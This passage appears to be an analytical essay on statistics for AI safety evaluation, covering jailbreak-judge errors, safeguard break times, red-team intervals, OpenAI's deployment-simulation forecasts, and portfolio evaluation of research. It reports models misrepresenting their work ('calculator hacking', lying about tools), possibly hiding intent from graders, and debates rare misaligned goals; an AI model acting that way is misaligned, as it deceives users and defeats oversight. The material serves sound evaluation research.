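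The same comparison included requests that were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Two clearly would not break it, and seven were borderline. The reported success rate of over 80% in this category is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the models.

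### Errors by the judge

Even with sensible requests and equal numbers of attempts, the judge can create a false difference. If a share α of replies is truly harmful, the judge will on average flag a share

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that it catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful replies half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for example, the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones for one model, while the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%.

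Judge errors distort results even more when harm is rare. Suppose a safeguard halves the true rate of harmful replies from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured rate then falls only from 1.10% to 1.05%, a reduction of less than 5%. A person has to check each flagged reply before counting it as a failure.

Published error rates for judges are often much higher than 1%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general language models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. For every 100 harmful replies, the classifier would flag about 117 replies and the most lenient language model about 7.

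*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges are on average only slightly better than chance when the replies come from attacks. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful as actually harmful. (The paper swaps this percentage with the one for the remaining replies.) Results were especially unreliable for attacks that generate thousands of replies, because false alarms accumulate with repeated sampling.

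The researchers labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged, so the chance-level accuracy applies only to those replies. Accuracy on all replies would be higher, because the sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. This does not affect the finding that many reported successes are false, since every reported success is a flagged reply.

A comparison can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences that did not exist, and for several measures of agreement the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample and using it to correct the judge. For example, suppose a judge flags 12% of all replies. In the sample, it flags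 11% and people flag 5%, so it overcounts by 6 percentage points and the corrected rate is 12 − 6 = 6%.

This correction works less well for rare harms. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Testers could instead check every flagged reply and a sample of the others, though they would still miss most of the harmful replies that the judge didn't flag.

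A fair comparison of two safeguards needs the same genuinely harmful requests, the same number of attempts and the same rule for combining their results. It also needs judge error rates measured separately for each model and attack. Attackers should have an equal chance to adapt their attacks to each safeguard. An attack developed against one safeguard is a weaker test of another, so a new safeguard can look better simply because the attacks were designed for an older one.

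### Ten minutes against seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its success therefore can't be used to rank the systems, but the time it takes to break each one might be. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one safeguard against biological misuse took an expert about 10 minutes to defeat, while a safeguard on a model released six months later took over 7 hours. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

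Each time comes from a single test, so the ratio between them is uncertain. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of trying, so break times have an exponential distribution. If both safeguards have the same average break time, the first time divided by the sum of the two is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that the second time is more than x times the first is then 1/(1 + x), or 2.5% when x = 39.

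The 95% interval for the ratio of the average break times therefore runs from 1/39 of the observed ratio to 39 times that ratio. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the interval runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second safeguard was probably harder to break, but the data do not show whether it was slightly harder or a thousand times harder.

One break after 10 minutes and another after 7 hours don't rule out a small difference between the safeguards. A safeguard with an average break time of 10 minutes would almost never last 7 hours, but a single break after 10 minutes doesn't show that the average is 10 minutes. That result is compatible with an average between 2.7 minutes and 6.6 hours, and one break after 7 hours is compatible with an average between 1.9 hours and 11.5 days.

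The exponential assumption may make the interval too wide. If a break requires four steps in sequence, each with an exponential duration and the same average, the total time varies less and the interval narrows to between 9.5 and 190. Four independent breaks of each safeguard would give the same interval for a 42-fold ratio without assuming four steps. The breaks would need different experts, because someone who has already found an attack will not take 7 hours to find it again. But if experts differ greatly in skill, the interval from one test of each safeguard could be wider than the exponential one.

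The choice of example also matters. AISI has tested more than 30 systems by various methods and presents this pair to illustrate progress. If an analyst could choose from ten independent pairs of equally strong safeguards, there would be a 21% chance that at least one pair showed a 42-fold increase.

Among other differences between the two tests, the weakness in the earlier system was already public, so the 10 minutes excluded the time someone else had spent discovering it, while the 7 hours included developing a new attack. Part of the 42-fold gap therefore reflects the difference between finding a known attack and inventing one. Still, the expert's need for a new attack suggests that the later safeguard was better, at least against people who rely on published methods.

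AISI does not name the systems, so they may come from different companies. Its results show that companies differ greatly even among recent releases. Basic attacks work on some systems, while others take experts many hours to break. The press release's phrase "between model generations" suggests a trend over time, but a difference between two companies could produce the same numbers. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that progress "is not universal" and varies with the company and the type of request.

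The times also don't measure severity. A safeguard that takes 7 hours to break could still be the worse one if the information behind it is much more dangerous. AISI counted a safeguard as broken when the model complied with most of the harmful requests, and warns that the answers might be inaccurate or useless to a novice. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly criticize red-teaming in general for usually stopping once harmful text appears and rarely checking what the attacker could have done with an ordinary web search. They propose comparing how well people perform a harmless stand-in task with and without the model.

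### Intervals for small tests

Many red-team tests have fewer than a hundred trials, and the usual confidence interval for a proportion works badly on them. The interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials, and it assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using it for small tests, partly because, as with crash counts, it has zero width when there are no failures. The table compares it with four alternatives for a test of 520 prompts.

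| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −0.18% to 0.57% |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.58% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.73% | 0.03% to 1.08% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0 to 0.71% | 0.005% to 1.07% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.005% to 0.71% | 0.05% to 1.07% |

The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and bases its interval on the spread of their averages. If the results contain no failures, the new samples contain none either. The Wilson interval contains every failure rate that a normal-approximation test would not reject, with the spread calculated from the rate being tested rather than the observed rate. The exact interval is the binomial counterpart of the Poisson interval used for car crashes. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then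 updating on the results.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% normal-approximation interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size.

Simulations from 2026 support using the Wilson interval for small samples. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a study of AI agents that operate a computer, the normal interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time after three runs of a task, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* found that the normal interval's coverage could fall to 60% in samples below 50, and that the Wilson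 and exact intervals were both reasonable. For tests of fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail rate and advises against bootstrap intervals, which were too narrow in nearly all of the simulations.

An interval method can have good average coverage but poor coverage at very low failure rates. The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so few were close to zero. If the true rate is 0.03%, about 14% of tests with 520 prompts will contain at least one failure, and in all of those tests the Wilson and Bayesian intervals will lie entirely above the true rate. Both methods therefore have only 86% coverage, compared with 99% for the exact interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide for general use, but it is the safer choice for rare failures. The normal interval is far worse than the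 others. At a true rate of 0.1%, it contains the true rate in only about 40% of such tests, because most of the rest have no failures.

When two models answer the same prompts, an interval for the difference in their failure rates should account for the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and ran faster. The Bonett and Price method adds two imaginary prompts to the data, one that only the first model fails and one that only the second fails, and then applies the normal-approximation formula. If safeguard A never fails in 520 prompts and safeguard B fails once, the interval for B's failure rate minus A's is −0.46 to 0.84 percentage points, so either safeguard could be better.

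All these intervals are too narrow if the trials are not independent. Test prompts often come in families of similar wordings, and a model that resists one prompt in a family will probably resist the rest. If each family has m prompts and results within a family have correlation ρ, n prompts provide roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

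The bootstrap can help here if it resamples the right units. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true overall score only 17% of the time when only repeated runs were resampled. Resampling the computer settings as well raised coverage to 56%, and adding the task scenarios raised it to 95%. Arawjo's warning against the bootstrap applies to small sets of single results, where there is little to resample.

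Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model shows why testers need to state what they are counting. The model gave a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, and Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from this result. But the testers sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The interval therefore applies to prompts. The risk to users depends on the share of replies that are harmful, which readers cannot calculate from the published figures.

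## Replaying real conversations to compare a new model with an old one

Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so their results do not measure how often ordinary users will encounter failures. To estimate that, a developer can take conversations people have already had with an existing model and see how an unreleased model would have replied. OpenAI introduced this method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and has begun using it before releases. The details come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

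### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed anything that identifies the user. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message, delete the rest and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks each reply for 20 unwanted behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The share of replies flagged for a behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

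Once the model is public, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, over two weeks starting a week after its release. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that calls the model directly, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

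A separate automated audit looks for misbehaviour not yet on the list. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its web browser but presents this as a search.

### Why both models should get the same conversations

What people ask a chatbot changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Someone who compares the old model's rate last month with the new model's rate this month could therefore mistake a change in the users for a change in the model. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids this problem.

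Replaying the same conversations can also reduce random noise. Suppose a developer replays a million conversations with each model, and the old one fails on 100 and the new one on 91. If these counts came from two separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance (P ≈ 0.56). But suppose both models failed on the same 88 conversations. Then the old model alone failed on 12, and the new model alone failed on 3. Only these 15 conversations help show which model is worse, because the models either both failed or both behaved well on the other 999,985.

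If the models were equally likely to fail, each of the 15 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The chance of 3 or fewer going against the new model is

(1 + 15 + 105 + 455)/2¹⁵ = 576/32,768 ≈ 0.0176,

where the four terms count the ways of choosing 0, 1, 2 or 3 conversations out of 15. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a two-sided P value of about 0.035. This is the exact version of McNemar's test.

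The result is statistically significant, but the new model's failure rate is only 9% lower. The result would also be less convincing if the developer had tested 20 behaviours and picked this one. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 20, and 15 disagreements would then have to split at least 14 to 1 to be significant.

Pairing removes more noise when the two models often fail on the same conversations. Suppose each model has an elicitation probability of 10% on the same 1,000 conversations and zero on all others. Each fails on about 100 conversations, but both fail on only about 10. They disagree on about 180, so pairing hardly helps. It helps most when the failures come from conversations on which a model fails nearly every time.

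### How the forecasts turned out

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases). For a behaviour that occurs in 10 replies per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking, when the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. To check, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so a change in what users asked could not explain any difference between the replayed and original results. They estimate that if the software had copied the product perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

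To compare models, a developer mainly needs to know whether each behaviour will become more or less common. Among harmful-content behaviours, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right for 7 (54%). Including the behaviours that the usual test does not cover lowers the simulation's accuracy to 84%.

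Both methods forecast the same 13 changes, so the exact test applies here too. The methods disagreed on five, and the simulation was right on all five, which gives P = 0.06. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where the usual test predicted no change because neither the old nor the new model had failed on any of the reused prompts. The evidence that simulation is better is therefore weaker than it looks from the gap between 92% and 54%.

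Another difficulty is that before a release, a developer sees only the forecast changes and can't know which actual changes will be large. In the harmful-content rates that Williams and colleagues publish, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. In one of those 10, it forecast that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80%, but they fell by about 10%.

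A simple baseline is to forecast that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. Across all 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this no-change forecast on average (P = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but selecting those behaviours guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. A no-change forecast cannot rank two models, so the simulation's failure to beat it matters more for estimating rates than for telling which model is worse.

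OpenAI's page calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered. According to the paper, the researchers first registered forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release. In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the software and registered new forecasts. The March forecasts were not significantly better than those from the reused prompts (P = 0.13), but the April forecasts were (P = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had made the reused prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it, which they did after seeing the outcomes, raised the April P value to 0.047. They warn against treating the final result as confirmatory.

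### When the grader errs more often than the model

The grader flagged extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged only 5 in every 100,000 harmless replies could produce that figure even if the model never wrote anything extremist.

The check after release would not expose such a problem, because it uses the same grader. If the grader wrongly flags 4.6 replies per 100,000 both before and after release, the forecast looks perfect. The median error of 1.5 therefore measures how well the replay predicts the grader's flags, and it reflects how well the replay predicts misbehaviour only to the extent that the grader is accurate.

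False alarms also weaken the comparison between models. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000. Over a million conversations, that adds about 10 false failures for each model, nearly all in different conversations. The split of 12 to 3 becomes about 22 to 13, and the P value rises from 0.035 to 0.18.

Pairing makes the grader's false alarms fairly easy to remove, because people have to read only the 35 disagreements rather than two million replies. They can do this without knowing which model wrote which reply. This would not recover failures that the grader missed, but if the grader misses the same share for both models, the main drawback is a less sensitive test.

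A grader is harder to deal with if it misses more of one model's failures than the other's. OpenAI's grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of dishonesty, such as when the model states as fact something its reasoning treats as false. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. A new model that did so would look more honest than the old one even if it lied just as often.

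### Whether models take the replay for a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replays and at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary evaluations. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

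GPT-5.2 also seldom explicitly considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in two groups of alignment evaluations. The rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. It is therefore unlikely that the replay forecasts are low because the model suspected a test and behaved better.

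Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models they tested handled these situations worse in evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect purposes moved the results in opposite directions. Replays may be accurate partly because they give a model little reason to guess at a purpose.

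### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says that its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that a million replays contain no example is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

Over a billion real conversations, the same behaviour would occur about 100 times.

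Comparing two models takes even more replays. If only one model fails in each of five conversations, the smallest possible P value is 0.06, so a significant result needs at least six such conversations, all in the same direction. If the old model fails once in ten million conversations and the new one never does, collecting six would take an average of 60 million replays with each model. Replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance would reduce this number, and extrapolating from elicitation probabilities might too. Neither method helps with a failure that no existing conversation can trigger, such as misuse of a tool that the old model did not have.

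The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues calculate that 700,000 conversations are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The calculation allows for up to ten new kinds and assumes that the audit never overlooks one that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

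In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presented deployment simulation as one of several methods, along with fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limitations. The June page says more specifically that simulation complements red-teaming and targeted tests for rare dangers but does not replace them.

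### Long tasks

The new model writes only one reply in each replay, and everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model. The replay therefore doesn't capture how users would react to the new model's replies, or how its earlier replies would affect its later ones. This could matter for behaviours that build up over a conversation. For example, the forecast rate of encouraging emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 32.1. Differences between the replay software and the product may also explain that gap, and simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

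The problem is more serious for agents. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing damage at each of 200 independent steps, the chance of damage over the whole task is 18%. In practice the steps are not independent, because an agent that has just run into an obstacle may be much more likely to do something harmful next. So a developer cannot work out the risk of the whole task from the average risk per step.

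Agents also act on files, websites and other systems that will have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

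Using these tools to replay GPT-5.4's tasks with the same model gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. Replaying the tasks with GPT-5.5, then unreleased, gave higher rates for most behaviours. Before outside users had GPT-5.5, the comparison indicated that it was worse, which is the kind of warning the method is meant to provide.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes simulated tests of customer-service agents, points out that simulating a tool leaves its lasting effects untested. Some failures may also appear only when a model works for a long time on real systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks led to new kinds of failure that existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and restored some of it after adding new evaluations and monitoring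 of whole tasks.

### Does mild misbehaviour predict grave misbehaviour?

A new model might do better than the old one on every behaviour common enough to measure and still be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Mild failures are a good guide to severe ones only if the two have the same causes, and the same is true of near misses and crashes on the roads.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, 13 of the 20 measured behaviours became more common and 7 became less common. Lying about tools more than tripled, while needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half. Adding up the rates would not give a useful overall measure, because the four most common behaviours, all forms of dishonesty or overconfidence, make up 72% of the total for GPT-5.4. If extremist content became ten times as common, the total would rise by only 3%.

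Researchers disagree about whether the gravest risks come from models that behave well nearly all the time. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) is an exchange on this question from November 2026. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) Rohan Subramani, who started the exchange, is about 90% confident that current AI systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, Subramani puts the chance that this will remain true up to early superintelligence at about 80%, so the chance of both is about 72%. Subramani still believes that the existential risk from such systems would be above 10%, because of what they might do on the few remaining inputs.

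Owen Cotton-Barratt disagrees with that last step, and expects most of the risk to come from systems that consistently have large-scale goals nobody intended. Cotton-Barratt thinks rare bad goals make catastrophe more likely, but tentatively doubts that they more than double its chance. Doubling matters because if rare bad goals multiply the chance of catastrophe by m, removing them would eliminate a share (m − 1)/m of the risk, which is more than half only when m is above 2.

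The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questioned Subramani's first claim by asking whether it would also be true of human slaves. Enslaved people may do what their owners want nearly all the time without sharing their owners' aims, so good behaviour on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of what someone would do if free to choose. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic makes a compatible point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

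If Subramani is right, the danger comes from inputs that may be too rare to appear in a million replays. Replays would reveal the danger Cotton-Barratt describes only if a model with unintended goals acted on them in everyday conversations. Few ChatGPT conversations give a model something to gain by acting on such goals, so a developer would have to create situations that do to find out whether it would.

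## Research funding and product tests judged as portfolios

Developers and funders often choose among dozens of ideas, most of which will achieve little. Portfolio evaluation means judging the whole set by its total gain and total cost, because a few ideas may produce most of the value. Technology companies use this approach for product tests, and governments use it for research. It suits safety measures less well because their extreme outcomes are losses.

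### Product tests at Bing

In an A/B test, a company shows a change to some randomly chosen users and compares them with users who do not see it. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies these tests at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), describes the data in detail. The researchers selected 1,505 experiments and analysed 1,466 after removing some with engineering or design problems. The average test had about 20 million users.

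The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The middle half of the measured changes covered a range 0.036% wide, but the largest gain was 1.525%. The experiment that produced it accounts for about 40% of the variance across all 1,466 experiments. People at Bing valued a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Each measured change is a true effect plus noise. Azevedo and colleagues assumed that the noise follows a bell curve and that the true effects follow a Student t distribution, which has Pareto-like tails. The best-fitting tail exponent was α = 1.15 in the draft, and a 2019 overview uses 1.31. At either value the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The top 2% of ideas, or about 30 in a set of this size, produced 74.8% of the gains in a later version of the paper, as quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing* from the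 newsletter Marketing BS.

Software bugs can also produce extreme results and make a tail look heavier than it is, so the researchers discarded any experiment with signs of a fault. The estimated tail depends on the measure too. For two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important than the success rate, α was about 4. But the measured effects on one of them had a standard deviation of 0.158%, the same as the average standard error. Nearly all of that variation could be noise, so the data are weak evidence about the tail of the true effects.

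### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with a fixed number of users can run a few precise tests or many imprecise ones. Azevedo and colleagues show that the better choice depends on whether α is above or below 3.

Suppose the company adopts only ideas whose measured gain is several standard errors above zero. With n users the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so the test reliably finds ideas whose true gain exceeds some level L that is also proportional to 1/√n. In a Pareto tail, ideas above L contribute an average gain proportional to L^(1−α). The value of testing one idea on n users is therefore proportional to

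n^((α−1)/2).

If the company divides N users equally among I ideas, each test has N/I users. With N fixed, the total value is proportional to

I × (1/I)^((α−1)/2) = I^((3−α)/2).

When α is below 3, the total rises with the number of ideas, because the largest effects make up most of the value and even a small test can detect them. When α is above 3, the total falls as the company divides its users among more tests, because small tests miss the modest improvements that matter most.

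At α = 1.15, the rough formula implies that testing 20% more ideas with the same users multiplies the total improvement from testing by 1.2^0.925, a rise of 18.4%. The full calculation in the 2018 draft gives 18.49%. At α = 1.31, the rough formula gives 16.7%, and the later version quoted by Marketing BS gives 17.05%. At α = 5, the same change would reduce the total by 17%. These percentages are changes in the improvement from testing, not in the overall quality of the search engine. The 2018 draft also estimates that a test with 1 million users would provide 75% of the value of one with 20 million.

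These formulas apply only to small tests. Once a test is precise, more users help only with ideas whose effect is close to zero, and mistakes about those do little harm. A company whose ideas have light-tailed effects may therefore also do better with more tests if it has plenty of users. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) models the effects of ideas at Netflix with bell curves, which have very light tails, and still concludes that Netflix should run many more tests with fewer users each, provided that testing costs nothing. With a bell curve, tests have a best size, and a company should not shrink them below it.

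Both studies also assume that extra ideas would be as good as the current ones. This was plausible at Bing because the team's preliminary screening did not seem to predict results well.

### The winner's curse

Companies adopt ideas that did well in tests, and some of those ideas were lucky. The measured gains of the winners are therefore too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If a company tests 100 ideas that have no effect, the best will typically show a gain of about 2.5 standard errors. In a typical Bing test that would be 0.056%, which is larger than nearly all the real gains.

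Marketing BS describes a common result in which a team tests 100 changes, adopts 23 and adds up their measured gains to claim a 28% improvement, while the company's overall figures have fallen slightly. Other causes may have lowered the overall figures, but the sum of the adopted changes' measured gains would still be too high.

The remedy is shrinkage, which moves each measured gain towards what is typical for such ideas. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, explain how to do this with a prior, a distribution of true effects estimated from past tests. If x is the measured gain, s its standard error and m(x) the probability density of measured gains, the best estimate of the true gain is

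x + s² × (the slope of log m at x).

Under a bell-curve prior, the slope is proportional to a result's distance from the mean, so every result shrinks toward the mean by the same proportion. If the prior has a Pareto tail, m falls roughly as x^−(α+1) far from zero. The slope there is −(α+1)/x, so the correction gets smaller as x grows.

The table shows both priors applied to a typical Bing test with a standard error of 0.0224%. The heavy-tailed prior has α = 1.31, and the bell-curve prior roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data.

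| Measured gain | Standard errors above zero | Estimate, heavy-tailed prior | Estimate, bell-curve prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.14% | 0.059% |

The heavy-tailed prior shrinks a measured gain of 0.054% by about 80%, although the gain would pass an ordinary significance test. Ideas with almost no effect are so common that the gain probably came from one of them by chance. A measured gain of 0.150% hardly shrinks, because chance errors that large are much rarer than excellent ideas. The bell-curve prior shrinks the smaller gain too little and the larger one far too much.

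The usual 5% significance level is therefore a poor rule for choosing ideas. If adopting an idea costs nothing, the company should adopt any idea whose measured effect is more than 0.47 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a one-sided P value of 32%. If adoption costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, or P = 0.85%.

A safety team could shrink its results in the same way, but it would need a prior. Bing had more than a thousand comparable tests to estimate one from. A team that has tested a dozen safeguards would have to assume the shape of the tail, and the second half of the table would depend mostly on that assumption.

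### Counting the cost of the failures

Returns on research are also very unequal. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found that the top 10% of projects or firms in each of their samples captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. They conclude that people assessing a research programme should focus on its few big successes and not condemn it for having many failures.

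They add that much of the risk remains even in a large portfolio. Suppose returns are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 2. The top 10% of projects then produce about 76% of the total return. The average return of 100 such projects has a standard deviation equal to 73% of its mean, so two equally good programmes of that size could easily have very different results.

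Returns can become very unequal even when all projects start with the same prospects, so unequal returns do not show that anyone can pick winners. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the Size Distribution of Rewards from Innovation*, simulated processes that might produce such returns. In one, every project starts with the same prospects and its value changes by a random percentage each month. If the monthly changes are around 20%, the top tenth of projects will hold 48% of the value after about three years and 93% after about 16.

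A review of the US government's energy research is a good example of how to count both successes and failures. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) examined 39 programmes that the Department of Energy had funded since 1978. The 17 programmes on energy efficiency produced about $30 billion in economic benefits, mostly from three projects on buildings. According to Grist, those three projects cost only $11 million in total and produced better refrigerator compressors, electronic parts for fluorescent lights and heat-resistant window glass.

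The return looks very different depending on which costs the evaluator includes.

| Costs included | Amount | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Three most successful projects | $11 million | about $2,700 |
| All 17 projects examined | $1.6 billion | about $19 |
| Whole energy-efficiency programme | $7.3 billion | about $4 |

The committee compared the benefits of the 17 projects it examined with the cost of the whole programme. This is the fairest comparison, because nobody could have known in advance which three projects to fund. It is also cautious, because it leaves out any benefits from the other projects. The 17 were not a random sample, but the comparison would still be valid even if the committee had happened to choose the best ones.

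Research on fossil fuels did less well. Programmes from 1978 to 1986 cost $6.0 billion and returned $3.4 billion, partly because the government rushed into large plants for making fuel from coal. Later programmes cost $4.5 billion and returned $7.4 billion.

Together, the 39 programmes cost $13 billion and returned $40 billion, according to the National Academies press release *Energy Efficiency and Fossil Energy Technologies Prove Wise Investment* (2001). Grist attributes about three-quarters of the benefit to the three building projects. The other 36 programmes returned about $10 billion, less than they cost, so the economic case for the whole set depends on those three. The committee separately valued environmental benefits at $64 billion to $90 billion, much of it from one pollution-control programme.

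A portfolio can reasonably rely on a few successes, since they are what the funder was hoping for, but the verdict on it is then sensitive to errors about those few. The National Research Council committee found no reliable way to measure how much of each success was due to the department, because companies and other agencies had contributed too. If the department deserved less than about a quarter of the credit for the $30 billion, the efficiency programme's economic benefits would not have covered its cost. The committee also found that the department had exaggerated the benefit of the window glass by ignoring the next best technology.

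### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, an American funder whose causes included AI safety, applied this reasoning to charity in 2016 under the name "hits-based giving". He argued that a funder trying to do as much good as possible should accept that most of its grants may fail, as long as a few succeed enough to make up for the rest.

A funder who takes this advice is hard to evaluate. Suppose it makes 40 grants, each with an independent 5% chance of a great success. It expects two successes, but the chance of none is

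0.95^40 ≈ 13%.

The chance of exactly one success is a further 27%, and in that case the funder's whole reputation depends on a single grant. A funder half as good at choosing, with a 2.5% chance per grant, would have no successes 36% of the time. A record without successes therefore lowers the odds that the funder is the better one by a factor of only about 2.8. The better funder would need 59 grants to bring its chance of having no successes below 5%.

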